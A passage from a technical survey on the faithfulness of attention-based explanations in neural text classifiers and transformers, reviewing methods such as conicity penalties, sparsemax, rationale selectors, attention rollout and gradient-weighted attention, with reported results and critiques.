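| Anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 |

Appending the word's own vector made little difference except on 20 Newsgroups. Adding xₜ to hₜ gave similar results, although on SST it preserved slightly more information about common input words than tying did. So it doesn't seem to be enough for a vector to contain its own word, and the encoder also has to avoid copying the model's prediction into that vector.

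This answers the complaint that a trained network hardly depends on its attention weights. It is weaker evidence that the largest weight falls on the word responsible for the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful weights as those that fall on the words a human reader would find relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and most of their datasets lacked the annotations needed to check even that. They acknowledge that the method isn't foolproof.

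Mohankumar and colleagues addressed the copying differently, by adding λ times the conicity to the training loss, which penalizes similar vectors. On SST, conicity fell from 0.68 to 0.20 and accuracy from 81.8% to 80.0%. After this training, removing vectors in order of attention changed the label much sooner on several datasets. Punctuation's share of the attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp reviews, where it makes up 11% of the text. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the old and new heat maps and preferred the new ones for 72% of Yelp reviews, 62% of SNLI pairs and 99% of the simplest bAbI stories.

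How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. On SST and IMDB, the new network was practically no more accurate than one that processes every word in isolation, so it lost most of what the encoder had gained from context. On Amazon reviews it kept most of that gain (92.9%, against 87.9% without context), but on questions about CNN articles accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2%. Dissimilar vectors also don't necessarily correspond to their own words. The vector at "film" could differ from all its neighbours and still hold the evidence from "dreadful".

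### Giving each word a score of its own

Both methods limit what the encoder can do. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a number s for each word in the vocabulary, which is the same wherever the word occurs:

c = Σₜ αₜ s(xₜ) hₜ

In the simplest version, the network learns one multiplier per word and applies it to the sum of the coordinates of the word's input vector. The idea comes from easily interpreted classifiers that give each word a fixed weight and ignore word order. Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped that a contribution from the word alone would reduce the effect of mixing. They tested this on five datasets with five encoders, including BERT, by deleting words until the label changed.

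With the usual scoring function, the scaling reduced the average share of the text that had to be deleted from 44% to 39% when words were ranked by attention weight. When they were ranked by the product of weight and gradient, as Serrano and Smith had done, it fell from 32% to 17%. For hospital discharge summaries, the scaling cut the number of deletions needed with the product ranking from 220 to about 44. But it made the raw weights worse at finding the single most important word. Deleting the word with the largest weight changed the label in 7.3% of texts, down from 8.4%. For the word with the largest product, the share rose from 11.7% to 14.0%.

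This is probably because word t now contributes αₜ s(xₜ)(θ·hₜ) to the score, so αₜ is only one of three factors, and a word with a large attention weight may have a tiny s(xₜ). The gradient of the score with respect to αₜ contains the other two factors. The scaling therefore improves explanations that combine attention with gradients much more than it improves the usual heat map of attention weights.

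Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that, in 40 of 50 comparisons, their product ranking needed fewer deletions to change the network's label than three other importance scores did. However, they computed the other scores on networks without the scaling. Adding the scaling improved those scores too in most cases, so part of the gain probably comes from the label being easier to change, whatever the ranking.

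### Fewer words with any weight

Softmax never gives a word exactly zero weight, so a heat map of a long review always includes hundreds of faint words. An alternative, sparsemax, picks the weights closest to the raw scores, and many of those weights are often zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) proposed using the words with non-zero weight as the explanation. They argued that building the explanation into the classifier favours faithfulness, because the mechanism that explains the decision can also influence it. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) gives another reason to want sparse weights. When a model was accurate even though its attention had picked out the wrong part of the input, the weights were usually spread out.

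Sparse weights still fall on encoded vectors, so attending to only a few vectors doesn't mean that only a few words are influential. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how widely the influence on each vector was spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For a BiLSTM on IMDB, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In the other five comparisons, sparsemax lowered the average by at most 0.10.

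Meister and colleagues also found that, on IMDB, attention agreed less with importance scores as they made it sparser. They suggest that sparsity leads the encoder to spread information over more vectors, but their own measurements of spread hardly support this. Part of the drop may come from the correlation they used, a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties but can't reach 1 when one ranking has many ties and the other has none. If only two of ten words have any weight, the other eight tie at zero, and even perfect agreement on every remaining pair gives 0.61. The drop is poor evidence that sparsity does harm, but the results give no reason to think that sparsity solves the problem of mixing.

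### Heat maps that survive small changes

Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention can vary between training runs. Replacing a word with a synonym can also change it. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give the example "This film is just plain horrible", which a network with ordinary attention classified as negative with 99.9% confidence. When they changed "film" to "movie" and "horrible" to "terrible", the network classified the sentence as positive with 59.2% confidence, and the attention heat map changed too.

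Their replacement weights have to meet three conditions on every text. The predictions must stay close to those made with ordinary attention, the k words with the most weight must stay mostly the same, and no small disturbance to the weights may change the prediction much. The training loss combines all three conditions. An inner loop searches for the disturbance that changes the prediction most, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to reduce that change.

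With BERT on SST, replacing one word with its closest synonym changed ordinary attention by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.315, and the new attention by about 0.000002. The new attention had an F1 of 0.907, compared with 0.912 for ordinary attention. It had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores than ordinary attention for all three encoders on all four datasets.

A heat map that didn't depend on the words at all would be perfectly stable, so stability is useful only in combination with the other conditions. The condition on the top k words also has a drawback, because it takes ordinary attention as the standard. If ordinary attention highlights "was" in a review that says "what a waste of time", the stable version is supposed to highlight "was" too.

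The condition on disturbances also conflicts with Tutek and Šnajder's view of what a repair should achieve. They count it in a network's favour if changing its attention weights alters its predictions, while Hu and colleagues train the network to keep its predictions stable under such changes. A network could satisfy both if small changes had little effect and large ones had a large effect. But because the two criteria disagree, a good result on either test can't settle whether attention has become more faithful.

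### Teaching attention with human annotations

One could also train the network to attend to words that people have chosen. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) studied sentences in which one party has an attitude to another, or helps or harms it. Annotators had marked the words that express the relation, such as "hurt" in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare". Zhong and colleagues turned these annotations into target weights A, spread evenly over the marked words, and added 0.3 times KL(A ‖ α) to the loss of an LSTM classifier, where α is the classifier's attention weights. This penalty grows as the classifier gives the marked words less weight.

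The annotations made the classifier more accurate. When the task was only to identify the kind of relation, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of news texts marked for opinions, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, which covers helping and harming.

To test faithfulness, they masked each word in turn and found the one whose masking lowered the network's confidence most. They then ranked the words by attention weight and added up the weights of all the words above that one. A random ranking should give about 0.5, and a perfect one 0. The network had seen masked words throughout training, so this test is less open than most to Hase and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar inputs.

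On GFBF, where annotators had usually marked only one or two words, the method worked very well. For correct predictions, the figure fell from 0.78 to 0.10, and 100 annotated examples were enough to bring it down to 0.12. The most influential word moved from eighth or ninth place in the attention ranking to about second.

On MPQA, training the attention made the explanations more convincing but not faithful. Readers compared heat maps from the two networks on sentences that both had classified correctly. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of about 700 judgements and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, and the rest were draws. But the trained attention ranked the most influential word about seventeenth on average, and the words ranked above it had a total weight of 0.688, which is worse than a random ranking.

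Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer annotations in MPQA are the cause. For example, one annotator marked "dissatisfaction over", although "over" is of little use to a network. Mixing may also contribute, because the added loss controls where the weight goes but not what the encoder puts in the vectors there. Readers who approve of the trained heat map are judging whether the network attends where they would, which is what it was trained to do.

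### Predicting from a few selected words

All these methods leave the classifier with access to the whole text through the encoded vectors. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had already tried a stricter design with two networks. A selector marks each word of the text as in or out, and a predictor receives only the words marked in, called the rationale.

Nobody tells the selector which words to choose. The two networks learn together by minimising

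(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

where y is the correct rating and ŷ the predicted one. The second term keeps the selection short and the third makes it consist of phrases. Because a choice between in and out has no useful gradient, Lei and colleagues trained the selector by sampling, much as others later trained networks to choose trees.

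They tested the model on beer reviews, which rate appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) separately. Annotators had marked which sentences concern which aspect in about 1,000 reviews. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that selected about as many words. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. The selected words were mostly on the right subject, which makes the selection plausible.

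The case for faithfulness is that the predictor receives only the selected words, so they are sufficient for its prediction and no deletion test is needed. This holds only if the selector doesn't run again. If someone deletes the unselected words and puts the shortened text through both networks, the selector may choose different words.

### How the selection can carry the answer

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes this design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. This is a stronger claim than saying the words were sufficient for the classification. Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out that the selector can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words.

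*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the selector picks the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. The predictor can then classify the review from the word's position alone, and it is right whenever the selector is. The selection is short, unbroken and sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't explain the prediction.

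To test whether anything like this happens in practice, they trained a separate classifier on the words the selector left out. If the selection contains the real evidence, this classifier should do badly. The table gives accuracy on descriptions of a beer's appearance, with about eight words selected from each. A classifier trained on the full text scored 87.1%, and guessing would give about 50%.

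| Method of selection | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues' selector | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same selector, trained with an opponent | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The selector in the third row also receives a prediction made from the full text, which makes a private code easy to learn. The eight words it selected predicted the label almost as well as the whole description, yet the words it left out were more informative than the words that remained after random removal. The selected words must therefore have conveyed the label by some means other than the evidence in them. In one review, this selector chose ". looks", "no" and "no" but left out "pretty gross".

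The last row shows Yu and colleagues' remedy. They trained the selector against a classifier that sees only the unselected words, and rewarded the selector when that classifier failed, so the selector has to include the real evidence. Accuracy from the unselected words fell to 73.6%, which is still far above guessing because the descriptions are repetitive and eight words can't include all the evidence.

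### A selector that nobody understands

Forcing the selection to include the evidence doesn't force the predictor to use it. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out that the selector can include all the evidence and also encode the label, by adding the text's first word for one label or its first two for the other. The opponent then can't predict the label from the remaining words, while the predictor uses only the code. The unused evidence even makes the selection look more reasonable.

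The problem in their second example is harder to detect. A black-box classifier labels the review after reading all of it, and the selector then picks the three most positive words if the label is positive, or the three most negative if it is not. Every selection would look sensible to a reader, but the words are picked to match a label the black box has already assigned, so they don't show why it assigned that label. A single selector network could learn to imitate both steps, and the black box would then no longer be visible as a separate part. Zheng and colleagues conclude that selected words explain a prediction only if people also understand how the selector picked them.

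They tested this understanding with two such models on SST, one trained by sampling and the other by relaxation. They replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection changed after 23% of these replacements in the first model and 34% in the second. In the second model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing. This shows that the students couldn't predict what the selectors would choose, though it doesn't prove that either selector was using a code.

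Later work has mostly changed how the two networks learn. *FR* (2022) has them share one encoder, on the grounds that both need to extract the same information from the text. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) notes that training the selector on human annotations can reduce shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues' result on MPQA is a reason for caution, because a selector that has learned to choose what people would choose can still add a code. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) builds the design on pre-trained language models but keeps the basic objective of minimising prediction error from a short, coherent selection. Zheng and colleagues' second example satisfies that objective perfectly, and a stronger language model makes it easier for the selector to work out the label before selecting.

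*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) makes a different criticism, that earlier selectors can't distinguish words with a stable connection to the label from words that only happen to correlate with it in the training data. This is a serious fault in a classifier but may be desirable in an explanation, because a faithful selection should include any coincidentally correlated words the predictor relies on.

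*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to reverse the order. The model first classifies the full text, and the selection then grows until it is enough on its own to give the same prediction. Since the prediction comes before the selection, the selector can't determine it. But the model now has to classify fragments as well as whole texts, which again raises the question of how it treats inputs unlike those in its training. And because the model made its prediction from the full text, the selected words show what would have been enough for that prediction, which may differ from what the model used.

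## Attention across the many layers of a transformer

The recurrent classifiers in the early experiments usually computed one set of attention weights per text, so it was clear which weights to show in a heat map. A transformer computes many sets. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes separate weights for every position in the text. For a text of 122 tokens (words or pieces of words), that makes 144 tables of 122 × 122 weights, or about 2.1 million numbers. Anyone who wants one number per word has to choose which weights to use and how to combine them.

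The architecture makes this choice harder. In each layer, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from the layer below, and a residual connection adds that average to the vector already at the position. Information can therefore travel up through the layers at its own position without appearing in any attention weight. A feed-forward network then changes the vector at each position separately. As a result, the mixing problem of the BiLSTM recurs at every layer.

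Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how closely the attention weights in each layer match the importance of the input words. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared these changes with the attention weights at the position where the model makes its prediction, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, where each vector still represents its own word. It fell to −0.11 in the third layer and was 0.29 in the last. In the examples they plotted, the weights above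 the third layer were almost uniform.

### Large weights on short vectors

An attention head transforms each vector before averaging. If f(xⱼ) is the transformed vector from position j, the head's output at position i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that the size of a contribution depends on the length of f(xⱼ) as well as on the weight. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. The second contribution is five times as long, but a heat map of the weights would shade the first position four times as strongly.

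Kobayashi and colleagues examined how much the lengths of the transformed vectors matter in BERT, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. Length mattered much more for a few special tokens. BERT's input begins with a classification marker, whose final vector is normally used to classify the text, and has separator markers at the ends of passages. Kevin Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that these markers, along with commas and full stops, receive remarkably large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors of these tokens tend to be short where the weights are large. The Spearman correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification marker and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. When they multiplied each weight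 by the length of its vector, the contributions of the markers and punctuation were generally small.

Clark and colleagues had suggested that a head attends to the separator when nothing else is relevant. The weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, but it can put its weight on a vector that adds almost nothing. The short vectors support this explanation. Common words such as "the" also have less influence in BERT because their vectors are shorter, which the attention weights alone don't show. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while the attention weights hardly depended on frequency (0.06).

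Weighting by length also improved the results for translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English transformers, matched each English word to the German word with the highest score, and compared these matches with human ones. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with plain weights and 25.0% with length-weighted ones. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%, and an older one, GIZA++, had 21.0%.

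The accuracy of the heat map also depended on the layer. When the model had just written "a" and was about to write "student", the early layers attended to "ein", the German for "a", while later layers attended to "Schüler", the German for "student". The 25.0% error came from matching the second layer's attention to the word just written. Averaged over all layers, the error was 60.4%. A user who picked a layer at random, or labelled the map with the next word, would get a much less accurate map.

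A vector's length still doesn't fully measure its influence. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a long vector can push the prediction away from the label being explained.

### Why the first token gets so much attention

Many transformers that generate text put a large share of their attention on the first token, even when it is only a marker or an uninformative word. BERT's separator suggests that the weight may fall there because the token's vector is short and adds little. A heat map can still make it look as if the model based its answer on that token. Multiplying the weights by the vector lengths is an easy way to check this explanation for a particular model. BERT's first token is a weaker example than the separator, since its correlation was only −0.34.

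Some of the imbalance has a simpler cause: in a model that generates text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Every position can therefore attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. If such a model divides its attention evenly over the available tokens in a text of four, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 of the total weight of 4, which is more than half, even though the model has no preference for it. The last token receives 0.25.

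### Tracing attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights through all the layers. They average the heads' weights in each layer to get a table A, then replace A with ½A + ½I to account for the residual connection. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector at its own position. They then multiply the resulting tables, from the top layer down to the first, to get each input word's share of each final vector.

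Take a two-layer model that reads "bad film" and makes its prediction from the final vector at "film". Suppose its weights are as follows.

| Layer and position | Weights on "bad" and "film" | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at "bad" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, at "film" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Layer 2, at "film" | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.20, 0.80 |

A heat map of the top layer would highlight "film", with a weight of 0.6. But the vector at "film" had already received a lot of information from "bad" in layer 1. Information from "bad" can reach the final vector by two routes, through the middle vector at "bad" (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18) or through the one at "film" (0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36). Rollout adds the two, giving "bad" a share of 0.54 and "film" 0.46, so it ranks "bad" above "film", the reverse of the heat map.

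Their second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each input word to the final vector. Each route is limited by its narrowest pipe, so "bad" gets 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 and "film" gets 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.65. Flow tends to spread credit over several words like this. It is also slow, because doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by about sixteen.

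Rollout and flow correlated much more strongly with the placeholder test (0.71 and 0.70) than the top layer's raw weights did (0.29). However, the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, so most of the gain was available without tracing attention across layers. The correlations with gradients were similar, at 0.54 for rollout, 0.61 for flow and 0.53 for the first layer's raw weights. On DistilBERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the top layer's raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These three correlations are all weak and differ little.

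Rollout leaves out most of what happens between the weights and the prediction, including vector lengths and the feed-forward networks. It also treats attention and the residual connection as always equally important. If the transformed vector of "bad" had been zero in both layers, the model would have moved nothing from "bad" to "film", but rollout would still give "bad" 0.54. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of the exact changes in the model's internal vectors.

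Rollout also gives the same map for every label, so it can't separate what supported classifying a review as positive from what counted against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) favours rollout as a close reading of how the model routes information, but notes that the result doesn't depend on which class scores highest.

The bias towards early tokens grows with each layer. Suppose the second of two tokens always splits its attention evenly between the first token and itself. With the residual connection, it keeps 0.75 of its own share in each layer. After 12 layers it has 0.75¹², or about 3%, and rollout assigns the other 97% to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions that can attend to each token.

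*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on models that generate text and compared it with a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and records the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the suppression method. With images, rollout concentrated much of its score on the last two patches, perhaps because these models restrict where each position can attend. Average precision measures agreement with annotated answers, so the SQuAD comparison tests plausibility, and Abnar and Zuidema did not design rollout for such a test.

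### Adding gradients and relevance

Serrano and Smith's product of attention weight and gradient, which shows whether a position counts for or against a label, also works for transformers. Researchers compute it for every head, then combine the results by averaging them or tracing them through the layers as rollout does. Some methods set negative products to zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the label's score and divides it among the numbers that produced it, then divides each share among the numbers in the layer below, until it reaches the words. If a score of 4 is the sum of 3 from one vector and 1 from another, the first vector receives three quarters of the relevance. Real layers need more complicated rules, and different rules give the same words different relevance. Researchers have also multiplied the relevance of each attention head by its gradient.

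### Testing the direction of a word's effect

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether an explanation correctly shows if its highest-scoring item supports or opposes the model's prediction. They removed the word or image region with the largest score and checked the model's confidence in its original prediction. Removing an item with a positive score should lower confidence, so they counted a violation if confidence rose. In one of their examples, a model classified a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. "Good service" counts against that label, but a heat map of attention weights can't show this because the weights are never negative.

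The table gives the percentage of violations for simpler models and for transformers, averaged over three ways of removing an item. The simpler models mostly classify text with recurrent or convolutional encoders, and the transformers answer questions about images.

| Explanation | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weights | 30.9 | 45.4 |
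| Weights times vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Relevance of the last layer's heads | – | 46.1 |
| Relevance times gradient | – | 26.5 |
| Weights times gradient, last layer | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Weights times gradient, all layers | – | 21.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |

In the transformers, raw attention, vector lengths and rollout did barely better than random scores. Multiplying by gradients helped a lot, but even the best method was wrong about one time in five. Adding layers to the simpler models increased violations for almost every method.

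Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the gradient's sign, which shows whether an item helps or hurts the label. Their follow-up suggests that the gradient's size matters just as much. On Yelp reviews, attention alone had 31% violations. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 16%, by only the size to 15%, and by both to 2%. On AG News, attention alone had 28% violations, which fell to 18% with the sign, 7% with the size, and 3% with both. The size can't show direction, so it must have helped by picking a more influential item, whose removal was more likely to lower confidence.

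As with Serrano and Smith's removal tests, the result counts against attention only if one reads a large weight as support for the label. The test also treats a 0.1-point rise in confidence the same as a 50-point rise. When the text repeats the evidence, the change in confidence may be tiny and its direction accidental. Still, Liu and colleagues show that the usual tests can miss the problem. Explanations that failed the direction test had much the same sufficiency scores as those that passed, because those scores depend on many words at once.

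### Using methods built for input importance

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone would repair attention for this purpose. They observed that the goal of most papers in the debate was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed methods for this, including gradients, relevance propagation and deletion. These methods usually account for the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova concluded that there is no good argument for using attention for that goal and that user. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

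Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention weights to gradients. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, which is little more work than reading off the weights.

Their recommendation requires some care in choosing a gradient method. A plain gradient measures only sensitivity, while multiplying it by the input estimates how much the input contributed. If a score is 5x and x is 0, the gradient is 5 but the contribution is 0. Kobayashi and colleagues similarly criticize plain gradients, which leave out the size of the input just as attention weights leave out the length of the vector.

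Lopardo and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer and likewise concluded that gradients and LIME can capture more useful information than attention weights alone.

The strongest reply, based on results from larger transformers, is that a method designed to measure input importance doesn't necessarily measure it well. In Liu and colleagues' test, gradient times input got the direction wrong 50.1% of the time, more often than random scores did, and Integrated Gradients was only slightly better than chance. Both also had lower comprehensiveness scores than raw attention on these models (0.090 and 0.120, compared with 0.136). The best score, 0.318, came from a method that combines attention with gradients. Bastings and Filippova also cited a finding that gradient-based methods match words between languages better than attention does, but Kobayashi and colleagues' length-weighted attention,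 from the second layer, beat a gradient-based method at this task.

There is also no neutral measure to use instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent and what the input should be compared with. For example, "good" raises a review's score compared with a neutral word but lowers it compared with "excellent". They recommend that researchers report these choices along with the heat map. Differences in these choices explain some of the disagreement among importance scores, but they don't make attention a better measure. An attention map has its own hidden assumptions, including which layer to use and how to treat residual connections.

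Bastings and Filippova didn't endorse any one method, and they conceded that deletion can produce inputs unlike those in training and that some gradient methods are unreliable. They also doubted that any list of word scores could fully explain a deep network. They still thought it was worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model, and that attention might be useful for other purposes. In one experiment they cite, people completed a task faster with attention maps trained on human annotations than with random or ordinary attention.

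### Attention inside a standard framework

More recent work tends to use attention as one part of an explanation. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) combined it with Shapley values. The usual approach treats words as players in a game and runs the model on many subsets of them to see how much each word adds. Eggen and colleagues instead calculated each subset's payoff from attention weights, which required only one forward and one backward pass through the model. In the main versions, they set negative gradients to zero, multiplied the attention weights by their gradients, and averaged the results over all heads and layers.

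They tested the results on BERT models trained for three classification tasks, using masks to remove words. The table gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The attention rows use only the weights from the classification marker to each word. SHAP, a standard method, estimates Shapley values by running the model repeatedly.

| Explanation | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
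| Attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention alone did better than chance on every task, but adding gradients improved it by two thirds or more. The combination was about as good as SHAP on SST-2, better on IMDB and worse on AG News, with much less computation. But SHAP had the better sufficiency score on IMDB (0.179 against 0.208; lower is better), so which explanation is best there depends on which of the two measures is used.

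Shapley values have little to do with this success. In the version shown here, the payoff of a subset is the sum of its words' scores, so each word's Shapley value is a rescaled copy of its original score, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried payoffs based on the attention between words, for which the Shapley calculation does more than rescale the scores, but those did worse (0.166 on SST-2). The useful parts seem to be the gradients and the choice to read attention from the marker that BERT uses for classification.

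Eggen and colleagues give a reason not to dismiss attention for its lower scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are based only on the model's output, while attention describes how information moves inside the model. They say there is no widely accepted measure of how well an explanation describes this movement. This is a fair defence of attention as a description of the model's workings, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which words led to a prediction, because that question is about the output.

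### Learning to turn attention into word scores

All the methods so far combine attention weights by a fixed rule. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, instead trained a small network to find a rule. For each token, the network takes two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the classification marker to the token and one from the token to the marker. It passes these 24 numbers through one hidden layer of 16 units and outputs the probability that a person would mark the token as important.

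Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The tasks were sentiment (SST-2), hate speech (HateXplain) and finding errors in ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). People marked the important words in all the test sets, but the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training annotations for SST-2 and CoLA. The scores below are F1 scores against the human annotations, from 0 to 1.

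| Explanation | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best fixed method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Trained network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The trained network beat all the fixed methods on tasks it had not seen. The attention weights therefore contain some information about which words people consider important, and a method learned on some tasks can extract it on others. Rollout scored well below random marking on SST-2, which is another sign that combining more layers doesn't always help.

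The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the network could mark any number of tokens, while each fixed method had to mark the average number for the task. On CoLA the average was 15, and many CoLA sentences have no more than 15 tokens. The fixed methods must often have marked nearly every token, which would explain why they all scored between 0.32 and 0.36, below random marking. On a measure that uses only the order of the token scores, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than the network on CoLA and HateXplain.

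A more basic limitation is that agreement with human annotations measures plausibility. Mihaila prefers this measure because deletion tests produce unnatural text and provide no correct answer for comparison. But the network learned to predict what people would mark in texts that BERT had classified correctly, and Mihaila evaluated it only on correct predictions too. If BERT classified a hateful post correctly because of a username, the network would score better for highlighting the insult than for highlighting the username.

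### Helping a second model to translate

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, judged explanations by how useful they are to another model. They used eight methods to score how much each source word contributed to each word of a translation by a trained model, the teacher. They then trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs and fed these scores into the attention of its encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. If the scores capture how the teacher links source and translation, they should help the student.

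The table gives BLEU scores when the student's attention scores were multiplied by the map. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Marian and mBART are teachers, and mBART is much larger and was trained on many languages. All translations are into English.

| Map given to the student | Marian, German | Marian, French | Marian, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic |
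|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

Value zeroing keeps the attention weights but replaces one token's transformed vector with zeros, then measures how much the vectors at other positions change. Value zeroing and attention produced the two most useful maps throughout. With mBART, attention was less robust. When the researchers added the German map to the student's scores instead of multiplying, attention's BLEU was 25.0, slightly worse than with no map, while value zeroing's was 43.4. They noticed that mBART puts a lot of attention on the last source token, which may be the same problem as with BERT's separator.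 If that token's vector adds little, value zeroing will give it a low score, while a map of the weights will still give it a high one.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues present the BLEU scores only as a way of ranking the methods. The scores are not evidence of better translation in practice, because the student received the maps during testing as well as training, and the maps were calculated from the reference translation. A map can therefore reveal something about the correct answer, such as its length and the order in which it covers the source words.

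Even if the test is used only to rank the methods, it probably favours attention. The student is itself a transformer and receives the maps through its own attention. When the researchers trained another transformer to reproduce the maps, it learned attention maps most easily, and the maps it reproduced most accurately were also the ones that helped the student most. The researchers discarded the signs of the gradient maps and in most cases used only the first layer, whereas they averaged attention over all layers and heads. The results also depended on where they inserted the maps. Most maps made the student worse when fed into the attention that links the translation to the source. With Marian's German attention map, BLEU was 25.6 when they multiplied the student's scores by the map and 15.7 when they replaced the scores with it.

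## Attention heads as parts of a mechanism in language models

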